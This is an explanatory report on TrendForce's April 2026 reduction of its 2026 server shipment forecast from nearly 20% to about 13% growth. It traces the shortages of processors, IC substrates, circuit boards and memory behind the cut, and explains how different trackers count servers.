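# TrendForce's April 2026 cut to its server shipment forecast and the component shortages behind it

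## How servers are built, counted and held up by missing parts

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as storing a company's files, running a bank's database or answering requests from a phone app. Data centers hold thousands of servers in tall metal frames called racks. On 15 April 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce lowered its forecast for that year's growth in worldwide server shipments, the number of servers that factories deliver, from nearly 20% to about 13% (*Extended Component Lead Times Weigh on General Server Growth*, 2026). TrendForce attributed the cut to a shortage of parts rather than weaker demand. Suppliers of chips and circuit boards were serving the builders of AI servers first, so the builders of ordinary servers had to wait.

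### Who counts the servers

Kevin Lin founded TrendForce in Taipei in 2000, starting with DRAMeXchange, a service that tracks the memory chip market. According to TrendForce's *About Us* page, the firm now employs more than 200 people and covers displays, solar power and many other subjects. Its income comes from subscribers. A year of its biweekly Server Market Bulletin costs $7,700, according to TrendForce's *Membership Plans*, and the firm also sells quarterly datasheets on AI servers and monthly contract prices for server memory. Its press releases are free but much less detailed. The 15 April release gives growth rates but no number of servers.

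No one counts every server in the world, so analysts estimate the total using information from the companies that make and buy the parts. TrendForce combines published sources with first-hand data from component suppliers, contract makers that build servers to order (ODMs, such as Quanta), and brands that sell servers under their own names (OEMs, such as Dell). Parts are bought before servers are finished, so purchases can give an early indication of server output. For example, TrendForce's *Upstream Supply Chain Replenishment and Increased Demand Drive Global Server Shipment Growth* (July 2024) treated stronger buying of processors and management chips as an early sign of recovery, and considered it alongside surveys of the ODMs' supply chains.

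The results are estimates, even for past years. At the end of December 2024, TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-4Q24* (2024) put that year's shipments at 13.7 million. Three months later, *AI Server Industry Analysis-1Q25* (2025) put them at 14.6 million. The difference is 6.6%, nearly as large as the gap between the old and new growth forecasts for 2026.

Two other trackers, IDC and DIGITIMES, are useful for checking TrendForce's forecast. IDC (International Data Corporation), an American firm with more than 1,000 analysts, publishes a quarterly count of server sales. It gathers data from manufacturers, sales channels and buyers, then cross-checks the figures within each country and again by region, according to ChannelLife New Zealand. DIGITIMES is a Taiwanese technology news service with a research arm. It says its server analyst, Jim Hsiao, regularly surveys the supply chain for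 shipment data and knows the Taiwanese manufacturers best.

Server totals from different trackers are not directly comparable. In May 2026, *Global server market and shipments, 2026* (Hsiao, 2026) forecast almost 20 million servers for the year. Three months earlier, *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot* (Galabov, 2026), from Omdia, another research firm, had forecast 15.9 million. Most of the four-million gap probably comes from what each firm counts as a server, since their growth forecasts were much closer than their totals. It is safer to compare growth rates, and safest to compare one tracker's figures with its own earlier ones.

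### One AI server, many ordinary ones

A general server runs on ordinary processors. An AI server adds accelerators, chips that perform the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train or run AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs, which began as graphics chips. Others are ASICs, chips built for one kind of work, such as the TPUs Google designed for its own AI. The biggest buyers of both kinds of server are cloud service providers (CSPs), which rent out computing power or use it for their own services.

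The line between the two kinds of server is blurry. IDC's "non-accelerated" class includes any server whose owner added a GPU after buying it, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). "AI server" also covers a wide range. DIGITIMES estimated 1.81 million AI servers for 2025, but only a little over a million of those were high-end models with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the most powerful AI chips.

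The two kinds of server differ most in price. Suppose that in one year factories ship 900 general servers at $10,000 each and 100 AI servers at $150,000 each, for a total of 1,000 servers and $24 million. The next year they ship 850 general servers and 150 AI servers at the same prices. The number of servers has not changed, but revenue has risen 29%, to $31 million. The revenue figure alone would not show that general servers had become harder to get.

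The invented prices are fairly realistic. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast that AI servers would make up 17% of the servers shipped in 2026, and TrendForce put their share of the market's value at 74%. Those shares imply that an average AI server costs about 14 times as much as an average general one. IDC's actual averages for the second quarter of 2026 give a ratio of 13 to one. TrendForce's 13% is a forecast of units, which can move in the opposite direction from revenue. *Market Share* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm Gartner, found that shipments fell 1.5% in the second quarter of 2025 while revenue rose 89.9%. IDC (2025) requires anyone who quotes its trackers to state whether they mean units or revenue.

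Rack-scale systems make it unclear what counts as one server. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a full rack that works as one machine. It holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, plus 6 or 8 power shelves and 9 switch trays that connect the GPUs, according to Lenovo Press, the computer maker's technical publisher. A customer buys one rack, but each compute tray has its own processors and memory, so an analyst could fairly count it as 18 servers.

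Omdia evidently counts each compute tray as a server. Omdia's Galabov expected 71,000 high-density racks in 2026, most of them NVL72s, containing 1.276 million servers, or about 18 per rack. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) instead forecasts NVL72 shipments by the rack. Counting trays rather than racks adds about 1.2 million units to the 2026 total, compared with fewer than half a million in 2025, so a firm that counts trays will find faster growth from the same deliveries. The difference doesn't affect counts of general servers, which are the ones the shortage held back.

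### The scarcest part sets the pace

In a general server, the central processing unit (CPU) runs the software; most models have one or two. Memory, made of DRAM chips on small plug-in modules, holds the data the CPU is working on and loses it when the power goes off. Storage, on flash drives or hard disks, keeps data without power. The printed circuit board (PCB) is a stack of copper and insulating layers that holds the chips and carries signals and power between them. Electricity reaches the board at a higher voltage than the chips can take, so power-management chips (PMICs) lower it to the roughly one volt a processor needs and keep it steady. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a tiny separate computer that runs even when the rest of the server is off and lets an operator start, monitor and repair the machine remotely.

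A server missing any one of these is not a slightly worse server. It is a box of parts. For each part, divide the supply by the number that one server needs; the smallest answer is the number of servers that a factory can finish. Take a builder with orders for 10,000 servers at $10,000 each, and the following invented stock:

| Part | Needed per server | In stock | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 servers |
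| Storage drive | 4 | 40,000 | 10,000 servers |
| PCB | 1 | 9,800 | 9,800 servers |
| Memory module | 16 | 152,000 | 9,500 servers |
| BMC | 1 | 9,000 | 9,000 servers |
| Power chip of one particular model | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 servers |

The builder finishes 8,000 servers. If the power chip costs $3, then $6,000 worth of missing chips is holding up $20 million worth of servers and leaving 4,000 expensive CPUs unused in a warehouse. More CPUs would not raise output. Another 2,000 power chips would raise it only to 9,000 servers, because the BMCs would then run out.

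A builder's output falls only by the size of its largest shortage. If it is short of memory by 5%, BMCs by 10% and power chips by 20%, it loses 20% of its output, not 35%. This makes it hard to say afterwards which shortage caused a shortfall in output, particularly when different builders lack different parts.

A server can sometimes ship without all its planned parts. A customer in a hurry may accept 12 memory modules instead of 16, for example. But manufacturers can't leave out a power chip or BMC, and they can't easily substitute a different model because engineers lay out the board for a specific one. Switching means redesigning and retesting the board.

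Real cases can be as lopsided as the invented example. In November 2026, Canon said a shortage of circuit boards would cost it about ¥90 billion in expected medical equipment sales, TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reported. The boards were going to AI servers first.

### Full factories and inflated orders

When a part runs short, the first visible sign is usually a longer lead time, the wait a supplier quotes between order and delivery. Most of a long lead time is spent waiting behind earlier orders. A plant that makes 1,000 chips a week and has 20,000 on order will quote 20 weeks. If orders grow to 40,000, it will quote 40 weeks, even though it still makes 1,000 chips a week. So a doubled lead time means that orders have outrun output, not that supply has halved, and customers who did not order early will have to wait.

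Suppliers also fill their most profitable orders first, rather than in the order they arrive. For example, a chip plant running at its full capacity of 1,000 silicon wafers a week might earn $900 in profit on a wafer of power chips for AI servers and $500 on one for general servers, so it would fill the AI orders first. If those orders grew from 300 wafers a week to 600, the supply left for general customers would fall from 700 to 400. They would lose 43% of their supply even though their own demand had not changed and the plant was as busy as before. The trade calls this kind of rationing "allocation".

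In April 2026, foundries, the plants that make chips for other firms, were short of capacity, and TrendForce said that suppliers were putting higher-margin and urgent AI chip orders ahead of BMCs for general servers. TrendForce had similarly attributed the earlier shortage of ordinary memory to memory makers giving their limited wafers to HBM. The evidence is weaker for CPUs. Galabov thought it only "likely" that TSMC, the largest foundry, had favored AI chips, and suspected that disappointing yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) also contributed.

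Prices rise in a shortage, but not freely or fast enough to clear the queue, even when it would make sense for a server builder to pay $30 for a $3 chip that is holding up a $10,000 server. Large cloud companies sign long-term agreements that more or less fix the year's prices, as Galabov notes of CPUs. Moving production from one manufacturing process to another is also slow and complicated, so even a generous offer may not produce a chip this quarter. And AI customers can raise their bids too, because the machines they need to finish are far more expensive.

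Building another plant is a poor investment when the product is a cheap chip on an old manufacturing process, because a plant takes years to build and has to stay busy for many more to pay for itself. The supplier also has to judge whether the orders are real. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, describes how Intel was short of Pentium III processors in November 1999 and planned a new plant for early 2000. Later that year, large customers cancelled orders, and Intel warned that its sales would be flat. Cisco, the network equipment maker, wrote off more than $2.5 billion of inventory after resellers had inflated their orders.

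Those resellers were double ordering. They asked for more than they needed because they expected to receive less than they asked for. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyzes this as a "rationing game". Suppose a supplier has 800 chips, two buyers need 500 each, and the supplier divides the chips in proportion to orders. If both buyers order what they need, each gets 400. If one orders 833 instead, that buyer gets the full 500 and the other gets 300, so the other has a reason to exaggerate too. Once both order 1,000, each is back to 400 chips, but the supplier has orders for 2,000 when the real need is 1,000. Each buyer has responded sensibly to the other's behavior, without panicking or miscalculating.

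Transaction data support the idea, though the effect need not be enormous. In *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray, Huo and Yao (2019) studied a supplier and its 73 stores over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran low, the stores all rushed to build up their own stocks at once. The bullwhip effect is the extent to which shipments from suppliers swing more than sales to customers, and the rush raised the study's measures of it by 6% to 19%. Those percentages don't carry over to the chip trade, where lead times are longer and the sums at stake are larger.

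In January 2026, the three big memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, were asking customers to disclose who their end customers were and how much those end customers had ordered, to prevent overbooking and hoarding, according to a Nikkei Asia story summarized in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026).

Shortages make server shipments harder to estimate just when people most want the numbers. Orders for BMCs and CPUs are normally a good early sign of server production, but in a shortage they may reflect fear as much as need, and lead times calculated from inflated orders will be too long. Analysts' contacts may also stop talking. *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026), a DIGITIMES report from July 2026, cited a supply-chain source who said that some companies would rather not discuss their shortages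 for fear that suppliers would send the parts to someone else. Counts of finished servers are more reliable because buyers can't cancel a delivery after it has happened, but these counts arrive months later and may include machines that go into storage.

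## Why forecasters expected more servers, October 2025 to March 2026

In its first public forecast for 2026, published on 30 October 2025, TrendForce expected AI server shipments to grow by more than 20% and reach 17% of all servers shipped. That was slightly slower than the growth of about 24% it expected for 2025, which it had just trimmed because of restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and small delays to newer Nvidia systems. It gave no growth rate for servers as a whole.

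TrendForce's *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026), published on 20 January, forecast growth of 12.8% in total server shipments and more than 28% in AI server shipments. On 15 April, TrendForce said it had previously expected total growth to approach 20%.

| Date of forecast | AI servers, 2026 growth | All servers, 2026 growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | over 20% | none given |
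| 20 January 2026 | over 28% | 12.8% |
| Unknown, before 15 April 2026 | unknown | approaching 20% |
| 15 April 2026 | about 28% | about 13% |

The April cut therefore brought the forecast back to almost exactly where it had been in January.

### When the forecast rose

TrendForce did not say in April when it had forecast growth of nearly 20%, and no earlier public statement of that figure has turned up in English or Chinese, though subscribers may have seen one. The 5 February and 19 March 2026 issues of its *Server Market Bulletin* both contained forecasts of total shipments through the end of 2026, but the free summaries omit the numbers. By 9 April, the summary of another issue listed component shortages as a limit on general server growth. If the higher forecast replaced the one from January, it probably dates from between 20 January and 9 April.

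DIGITIMES forecast that server shipments would grow 19.2% in 2026, but this is not the missing TrendForce figure.

Simple arithmetic suggests that forecasters came to expect more general servers, though it gives less idea of when. If 1,000 servers shipped in 2025 and 150 of them were AI servers, roughly the share that TrendForce's figures imply, growth of 28% would bring AI servers to 192 in 2026. Total growth of 12.8%, to 1,128, would then mean that general servers rose from 850 to 936, or 10%. With total growth of 19.5%, to 1,195, general servers would have to reach 1,003, a rise of 18%.

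TrendForce's forecast for AI servers was about the same in January and April. Unless it rose and fell back in between, nearly all of the extra growth in the overall forecast must have come from general servers. Explaining the increase therefore requires explaining why buyers were expected to want so many more general servers during an AI boom.

### Inference and replacement

Training a model means building it from large amounts of data, and inference means running the finished model to answer requests. In its January forecast, TrendForce described 2024 and 2025 as years when the server market centered on training. From the second half of 2025, cloud companies turned toward inference to earn money from their models. Inference uses general servers as well as AI servers.

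Suppose an employee asks an office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot to summarize last month's customer complaints. Other software first has to check which files the employee may open, find the relevant ones and convert their text into a form the model can use. The model then writes the summary, usually on accelerators. Afterwards, more software may screen the answer, save the conversation and record the usage for billing. The steps before and after the model runs can be done on general servers, and the files and conversations need storage.

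This work grows with the number of requests and continues for as long as people use an assistant, whereas a training run ends. TrendForce expected Google and Microsoft to lead purchases of general servers because of traffic from Google's Gemini models and Microsoft's Copilot. It did not publish an estimate of how many general servers a given amount of inference needs, so the share of the forecast growth that came from inference is unknown.

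TrendForce also expected cloud companies to put part of their 2026 spending toward replacing old general servers. The companies had bought huge numbers of them in 2019–2021, and those machines would be five to seven years old in 2026. New servers generally do more work for the same electricity and floor space, which helps a company that also needs room and power for AI servers.

But replacement demand is easy to postpone, because a six-year-old server usually still works and its owner can keep it for another year if new ones are expensive or late. Replacing 100,000 old servers also takes only 50,000 new ones if each new server can do the work of two. AI spending can reduce replacement demand too. In its 5 February bulletin, TrendForce noted that Dell faced "budget crowding in traditional servers", which presumably means that customers were spending on AI some of the money that would have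 gone to ordinary machines.

### Agents and the demand for CPUs

An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, whereas a simple chatbot just answers. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model chooses a first step, such as opening a file. A CPU carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. The agent may repeat this loop dozens of times as it searches the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when some fail. Accelerators run the model, while CPUs run the tools and keep track of the task.

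DIGITIMES's special report *Agentic AI 浪潮來襲* (November 2026) divides the CPU's work in AI data centers into three jobs. Host CPUs manage the accelerators, and customers buy the two together in one rack. Other CPUs run the agents' tools inside sandboxes, closed-off environments where a mistake can't damage anything outside. Demand for these CPUs rises with the number of sandboxes running at once. A third group stores and fetches the data the agents need.

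The idea that AI needed more CPUs was around well before the April cut. In early 2026, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) wrote that both training and inference were using CPUs more intensively. Chip companies were also starting to sell products for this work. TrendForce's *2026 Agentic AI Wave* (2026), published a week before the cut, describes two launches in March: Nvidia introduced a rack of its Vera CPUs that customers could buy without GPUs, and Arm, a British company best known for licensing processor designs, announced its own server CPU and racks to hold it.

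TrendForce later described the change as a ratio of CPUs to accelerators. In October 2026, it expected that ratio to move from 1:8 toward 1:2 or even 1:1, based on the racks companies were planning, according to 蘇's *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026), published in June, had applied the move toward 1:1 specifically to inference clusters.

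A cluster with 8,000 accelerators needs 1,000 CPUs at a ratio of one CPU to eight accelerators, 4,000 at 1:2, and 8,000 at 1:1. CPU demand can therefore rise to four or eight times its original level even if the owner buys no more accelerators.

The effect on general servers depends on where the extra CPUs go. At 1:2, the cluster needs 3,000 more CPUs than before. That means 1,500 more general servers if the owner puts them in general servers with two CPUs each, but none if they go inside the AI racks. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 already has a 1:2 ratio, with 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs in the same rack. A higher ratio could even limit general server shipments, if the AI racks use processors or chip-making capacity that would otherwise have gone to general servers.

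The change in the ratio is also much larger than its effect on the whole CPU market, because most server CPUs still go into general servers. In July, DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI重塑AI基礎設施* (2026) forecast 48.6 million server CPUs for 2027, including 35.3 million for general servers and 9.8 million for AI servers. The AI figure was 84% higher than its forecast for 2026, but the increase was only about 4.5 million CPUs. According to 蘇, TrendForce's October forecast had total server CPU shipments growing 31% in 2026 and more than 40% in 2027. That is very fast for such a large market, but far less than a fourfold increase.

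These later figures don't show what TrendForce assumed in February or March. It had mentioned agents in January, but only as one reason for the shift to inference. By 8 April, it had published a report on agents that included a chart of the changing CPU-to-GPU ratio. Agents are a plausible reason for the higher forecast, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

### Bigger budgets

At the same time, the companies buying the servers were raising their budgets for capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. On 13 October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight companies would spend $520 billion in 2026, about 24% more than the $420 billion TrendForce expected for 2025. The eight were Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and Tencent, Alibaba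 and Baidu in China.

Less than a month later, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) put the growth rate at 40%. On 25 February 2026, TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) raised it to about 61% for the same eight companies as in October. Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounted for more than $178 billion of the forecast, nearly double its 2025 spending. The forecast for the eight companies had risen by $190 billion, or 37%, in four and a half months.

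The January server forecast also put capex growth at 40%, but only for the five American companies. That figure is therefore not an intermediate update between the November and February forecasts, even though it happens to match November's.

The February increase in capex came during the weeks when TrendForce probably raised its server forecast, but the two may not be connected. Capex is a poor guide to the number of servers. It also pays for land, buildings and power equipment, and an AI server costs many times as much as a general one, so a company can double its capex without buying more general servers.

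Capex also rises when the same parts cost more. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) put spending at about $830 billion, up 79%, after adding ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to the list. Microsoft's share was $190 billion, and TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of that to rising component costs. The budgets are good evidence that the cloud companies could pay for more servers, but weak evidence of how many would arrive.

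### A strong first quarter

Shipment data are better evidence, and they were strong. DIGITIMES estimated that 15.6 million servers shipped in 2025, up 4.8% from 2024. Fourth-quarter shipments rose 3.6% from the previous quarter, more than it had expected. The big American cloud companies were taking more general-purpose servers as well as more AI servers, and shipments to Amazon rose by more than 10% that quarter.

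The first quarter of 2026 beat expectations too. *Global server market, 1Q 2026* (Hsiao, 2026) found that shipments grew another 4% QoQ. Four quarters at that pace would amount to growth of about 17%, much faster than in 2025 as a whole.

Hsiao's explanation was similar to the one for the rising CPU ratio. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and edits software, were using CPUs to coordinate tasks and call tools, and the cloud companies had shifted their shipments toward general servers. Smaller cloud companies also ordered many more servers of both kinds. Ordinary businesses had begun replacing old machines, partly to run agents and partly because server prices were rising.

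Early buying makes the quarter's growth a little less impressive, because a business that buys a server in March to avoid an expected price rise won't need to buy the same server again in September. DIGITIMES did not say how much of the growth came from this. It published the result on 4 May, too late to influence the forecast that TrendForce cut in April. Still, manufacturers had actually shipped these servers, so inflated orders could not account for all of the demand. Parts shortages had not yet stopped total shipments from growing.

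### Early warnings

On 8 January, twelve days before the 12.8% forecast, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) listed the replacement of general servers as a source of growth, but warned that long lead times for PCBs and other key components might limit how many servers customers could deploy. The press release with the forecast did not mention shortages, and TrendForce did not say whether the forecast allowed for them.

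For the next two months, the bulletins' free summaries gave parts much less attention. On 22 January, the *Server Market Bulletin* described growth in both AI and general servers and listed only geopolitics and export controls as risks. On 5 March, it listed supply chain readiness as a concern, but in connection with Nvidia's move to new systems. The full issues, available to subscribers, may have covered ordinary parts in more detail.

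Other analysts were worried about memory. In February, Galabov reported that memory was very hard to get, with prices up 70% in a year, and feared the shortage would disrupt server manufacturing.

TrendForce's tone had changed by 19 March. The cloud companies were still raising their budgets, but the summary of that day's *Server Market Bulletin* described a "structural contradiction of extreme demand versus severe component bottlenecks". TrendForce cut its server shipment forecast less than four weeks later.

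## Processors, circuit boards and memory, the first shortages

The shortages behind TrendForce's April 2026 cut had been building for months. Intel ran short of server processors in the autumn of 2025. By January, circuit boards had long lead times and memory makers were checking their customers' orders for hoarding. AI contributed to all three shortages, but not always by taking factory space from ordinary servers. Problems at Intel's own plants also contributed to the processor shortage.

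### Processors

A processor starts on a silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across. Over roughly three months, a chip plant builds the transistors and their wiring one layer at a time, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. Another plant mounts the working dies on a small carrier board and tests them. A company that decides in January to start more wafers therefore gets few extra processors before May. Raising the yield, the share of dies that work, can be quicker. A plant that gets 72 good dies out of every 100 instead of 60 makes a fifth more processors from the same wafers.

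Intel had about 60% of the server processor market in 2025 and AMD had more than 20%, according to a UBS estimate cited in *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, a February 2026 Reuters story published by RTÉ. Intel makes most of its server chips itself. It makes its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons on Intel 7, a manufacturing process in its 10-nanometer family. For the newer Xeon 6, it makes the computing dies on a later process, Intel 3, but still uses Intel 7 for the dies that connect the chip to other devices. AMD designs its EPYC server chips and pays TSMC to make them.

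Intel's older production lines filled up first. In October 2025, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, blamed limited capacity on the Intel 10 and Intel 7 processes for lost sales of server and PC chips, according to CRN Asia's *Intel warns of CPU shortage as it reports ‘improved execution’*. AI was adding to demand for these processors, but Intel had little reason to buy more machines for a process it was moving away from. AI accelerators weren't taking up the capacity, because the companies that design them don't use Intel 7.

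AI chips and processors competed more directly at TSMC. Reuters reported, without giving a source, that TSMC had put AI chips first and left limited capacity for processors. According to TrendForce's *Server CPU Prices Up as Much as 20% Since March* (2026), a digest of press reports, AI ASICs, mainstream processors from Intel and AMD, and Nvidia's Vera CPU were all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Intel also buys some of its dies from outside suppliers. In its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said that making more of its future chips itself would give it better control of supply while advanced wafers were scarce.

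The memory shortage also made the processor shortage worse, because servers need both parts. A distributor told Reuters that when memory prices began rising in China in late 2025, customers hurried to buy processors to lock in memory at the lower price.

Reports of how long buyers had to wait vary enormously:

| Reported in | Processors | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Older Intel Xeons, for Chinese customers | up to six months |
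| February 2026 | Some AMD server processors, for Chinese customers | 8–10 weeks |
| March 2026 | Average in a report on PC makers | 8–12 weeks, up from 1–2 |
| April 2026 | Server processors, according to TrendForce | nearly one year |

TrendForce's digest on server processors also includes the 8–12 week average, but that figure came from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. According to DIGITIMES's summary, Nikkei's story was about companies such as HP, Dell and Asus struggling to get processors for PCs, so the average is a poor guide to servers. TrendForce's own figure of "nearly one year" covers PCBs and processors together, and TrendForce did not say whether it was typical or the worst case. The figures most likely differ because a few models took close to a year while many others took two or three months.

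Some buyers noticed no shortage. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that in October 2026, an executive at an American company that assembles Intel systems for businesses said processors were arriving normally. The executive suspected that Dell and Supermicro had reserved enough for ordinary business customers, whose needs are easy to predict. The hyperscalers, by contrast, would take everything Intel had and ask for more.

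Server processor prices rose steadily. ODMs told Taiwan's Commercial Times that prices had gone up 10–20% between March and late April, and the market expected Intel to add another 8–10% in the second half of the year. AMD was reportedly planning two increases totaling 16–17%. Prices rose faster in China, where by July some models cost over 40% more than in January, according to a Reuters report summarized in TrendForce's *Intel, AMD Reportedly Sign Long-Term Server CPU Deals with Chinese Customers* (2026).

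In February, Intel told Reuters that its inventory would be lowest in the first quarter and that supply would then improve. In March, DIGITIMES reported that Intel expected the supply pressure to peak around the end of that month. The balance sheet that Intel (2026) published in April shows that the value of its unfinished products rose 15%, to $9.0 billion, between late December and late March, while that of its finished products fell 10%, to $2.5 billion. This is consistent with Intel increasing production while drawing down its stock of finished chips. The figures include PC chips, so they are only a rough guide to servers.

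Supply improved after that. Intel's data-center revenue rose from $5.1 billion in the first quarter to $6.3 billion in the second. In July, Intel attributed some of the extra volume to better yields and shorter production times. In the third quarter, revenue reached $7.3 billion, 78% more than a year earlier and the strongest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Higher prices account for part of the revenue growth. Revenue grew about 43% between the first quarter and the third. If prices rose 20% over the same period, Intel sold only about a fifth more processors, and fewer still if customers moved to more expensive models.

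But demand grew faster than supply. On its July earnings call, Intel called the industry's supply constraints among the worst in its history and expected them to last for the foreseeable future. On 29 October, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was "disappointed" that Intel had not met demand in the third quarter. Part of the problem was now the newer process, Intel 3, whose yields and production times still needed work. Tan also blamed a shortage of carrier boards. An explosion in October at an Intel plant in Israel had killed two workers and shut the factory, which would reduce fourth-quarter shipments of 10-nanometer server processors, made on the older family of processes where the shortage had begun a year before.

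AMD sounded much more confident. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said on 3 November that AMD had secured the wafers, carrier boards, packaging and memory it needed for a large increase in supply (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). AMD expected its server revenue to double in 2027. Its sales of server processors to both cloud companies and other businesses had already more than doubled in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

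These results show that AMD got far more processors made, but not that it met all its demand. An analyst asked Su whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components. Su talked about planning with customers and suppliers, and Kovar's account includes no direct yes or no.

### New processor supply

Intel's largest expansion of production for its current server chips is in Ireland. On 13 July 2026, Intel announced that it would invest €5 billion at its Leixlip site to make more Xeon 6 processors and their successors on its Intel 3 process. Intel had already begun installing the equipment and expected to spend most of the money by the end of 2027, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Output should therefore rise in steps through 2027. Intel had also paid $14.2 billion to buy back a 49% stake in the company behind Fab 34, its plant at the site. Intel had operated the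 plant all along, so the buyback changed who profits from it but added no machines.

Intel also sold new shares in August to fund further capacity. Martin puts the amount raised at $20 billion, and Blackwood (2026), in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*, at $23 billion. The difference is probably the banks' usual option to sell 15% more shares.

TSMC was also adding 3-nanometer capacity. Commercial Times noted that TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned size, and attributed this exception to demand for processors and AI ASICs. AMD's next server chip, Venice, uses TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process. AMD began selling Venice in the third quarter of 2026, and server brands were due to offer the first machines with the chip by the end of the year.

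In its July report on server processors, DIGITIMES still saw a high probability that demand would exceed supply in both 2026 and 2027, because foundry capacity and memory were tight. It also expected processors based on Arm's designs to make up 32.5% of the market in 2027, or 15.8 million units. These processors make cloud companies less dependent on Intel and AMD, but they help less with the total supply because TSMC also makes most of them.

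### Carrier boards for processors

A die can't go straight onto a server's circuit board because its contacts are about a tenth of a millimeter apart or closer, while the board's are about a millimeter apart. The IC substrate, a small circuit board with very fine wiring, sits between them and fans the wiring out from the die's spacing to the board's. Its makers start with a stiff core of resin and glass cloth, then build up thin layers of insulation and copper on both sides. The trade calls these substrates "organic" because the insulation is a resin instead of a ceramic.

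AI accelerators use up a lot of substrate capacity because they are large. A production panel that fits 100 substrates measuring 50 mm square fits only 25 measuring 100 mm square. Larger substrates are also more likely to contain a flaw. If 95% of the small ones work and flaws fall at random, only about 81% of the large ones will work, so the panel yields 95 small substrates or about 20 large ones. Large substrates usually need more layers too, which means more trips through the production line.

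Xeon 6 processors need a demanding kind of substrate themselves. Intel joins their dies with EMIB, a technology that embeds small slivers of silicon in the substrate to carry signals between neighboring dies. In October, Tan said an industry-wide shortage of these advanced substrates was limiting Intel's output. The new equipment in Ireland can't fix this, because Intel can't finish the extra dies without substrates. The shortage may also have contributed to the first-quarter increase in unfinished products in Intel's accounts, since dies waiting for substrates would count as unfinished.

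By July, Intel was spending more on substrates. In October, it expected its purchase commitments for key components to rise significantly over the next several quarters. Such commitments encourage a supplier to expand because they guarantee it a customer. The supplier still has to build the production line, though, and Intel gave no expected end date for the shortage.

### Circuit boards

The main circuit board in a server begins as copper-clad laminate. A laminate maker soaks woven glass cloth in resin and bonds a thin sheet of copper to each side. The glass strengthens the laminate and the resin insulates it. A board maker then etches away most of the copper, leaving the wiring. It stacks many of these laminates, with more resin-soaked cloth between them, and presses them into a single board under heat. It then drills thousands of tiny holes and plates them with copper to connect the layers.

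Boards for AI servers need more of this material. A general server's main board usually has 12 to 20 copper layers, while boards for accelerators often have more than 20. A 28-layer board uses about twice as much laminate as a 14-layer board of the same size. It also takes longer to press and drill, and a serious flaw in any layer can ruin the whole board.

AI boards also need better material, because insulation absorbs some of the energy of a signal passing along the copper. The loss in decibels is proportional to the signal's frequency and to the material's dissipation factor, a measure of how readily it absorbs energy. Fast links between AI chips run at around 28 gigahertz. At that frequency, a signal crossing 25 cm of ordinary board, with a dissipation factor of 0.02, would lose about 26 decibels in the insulation and arrive with roughly 0.2% of its power. With a low-loss material whose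 factor is 0.002, it would lose a little over 2 decibels and keep nearly 60%.

Laminate makers reduce signal loss by changing both the resin and the glass. Few companies can make the special glass cloth, and Nitto Boseki of Japan is the leading supplier. Its low-expansion glass also goes into IC substrates, which have to stay flat when they heat up. A shortage of cloth can therefore delay both the processor and the board it sits on. New general servers also have fast connections and need fairly good laminate, so their makers can't avoid the competition for materials by using the cheapest grades.

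In April, TrendForce put lead times for both processors and boards at nearly a year, but did not give a price for boards or say which step in making them was at capacity. The bottleneck could have been the special cloth, the laminate, or the board plants' presses and drills, since a plant can often use the same equipment for both kinds of server.

Two items that the trade site I-Connect007 ran beside its copy of TrendForce's *Server Growth Slows on Component Delays; 2026 Shipments to Rise 13% YoY* (2026) suggest that board materials were at least part of the problem. In December 2025, PCB007 Magazine wrote that board plants using traditional chemical processes were struggling to keep up with the new materials. This was in the introduction to an interview with an executive who sells an alternative, so it is not disinterested evidence. In March 2026, Panasonic announced that it would spend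 about ¥7.5 billion on another production line in Guangzhou for MEGTRON, its brand of materials for multilayer boards in AI servers and other fast network equipment.

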